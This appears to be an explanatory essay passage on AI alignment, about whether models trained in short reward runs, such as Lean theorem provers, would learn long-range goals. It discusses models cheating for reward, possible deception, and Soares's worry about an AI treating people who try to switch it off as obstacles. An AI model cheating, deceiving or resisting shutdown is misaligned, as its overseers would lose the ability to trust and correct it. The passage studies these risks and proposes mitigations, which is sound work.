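Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to expect short-term goals even from models that work for days. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that training runs based on trial and reward might last "a week or a month at most", and that developers won't use runs that last a year. He therefore expects that, by default, a model will learn to get the highest score it can by the end of the run, cheating if necessary. A prover trained this way would learn to finish proofs before its time runs out, but training would never have rewarded it for a scheme that took three years to succeed.

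Shah agreed that training could accidentally make a model deceptive, and that this might even be likely. His argument is about how far ahead such a model would plan.

The runs may be getting longer, which could challenge Shah's argument. A commenter noticed that OpenAI described models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", and asked whether that undermined Shah's prediction. The commenter was relying on the episode summary by Wiblin, the podcast's host, which gives the limit as a week. Shah allowed a month in the interview itself, so OpenAI's description doesn't clearly conflict with his prediction. OpenAI was also describing how long models may act once deployed, which can be longer than any of their training runs. But companies want AIs that can do longer tasks, and if they lengthen the training runs to get them, Shah's argument gets weaker.

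A deeper challenge is that a model can learn a goal that extends beyond the length of its training runs. Suppose a model is trained in ten-minute runs and rewarded for every gold coin it collects. A model whose goal is to collect coins in the next ten minutes may behave exactly like one whose goal is to collect as many as possible forever. Both get the same reward, so which goal the model learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Similarly, evolution never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future.

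Someone who agrees with Shah can reply that the two goals will often lead to different behaviour. A prover with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible over all time might spend an hour of each run writing notes for its successors. It would then prove fewer theorems in that run, so training would discourage writing notes. This reply only works if what the prover does in one run can affect later ones. If every run starts from scratch, notes would be useless, and the long-range goal wouldn't reduce the number of theorems the prover proves in a run.

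Soares would add that a system may learn to pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Humans evolved to leave descendants, but we ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends, and we invented contraception. He expects the same of AIs, and worries that an AI very good at removing obstacles would treat the people trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

A critical review below his post accepts most of this but lists three ways to avoid the problem. An AI could want to reach its goal and also want to behave with integrity, as many people do. Developers might design its wants so that they don't extend to betraying anyone. Or they could avoid building AIs that pursue long-range goals on their own, for example by keeping people in the loop.

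The last option suits mathematics better than most kinds of work. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, a new run can use it with no memory of the run that proved it. Developers can therefore divide a long proof into short pieces and decide what to try next after each one.
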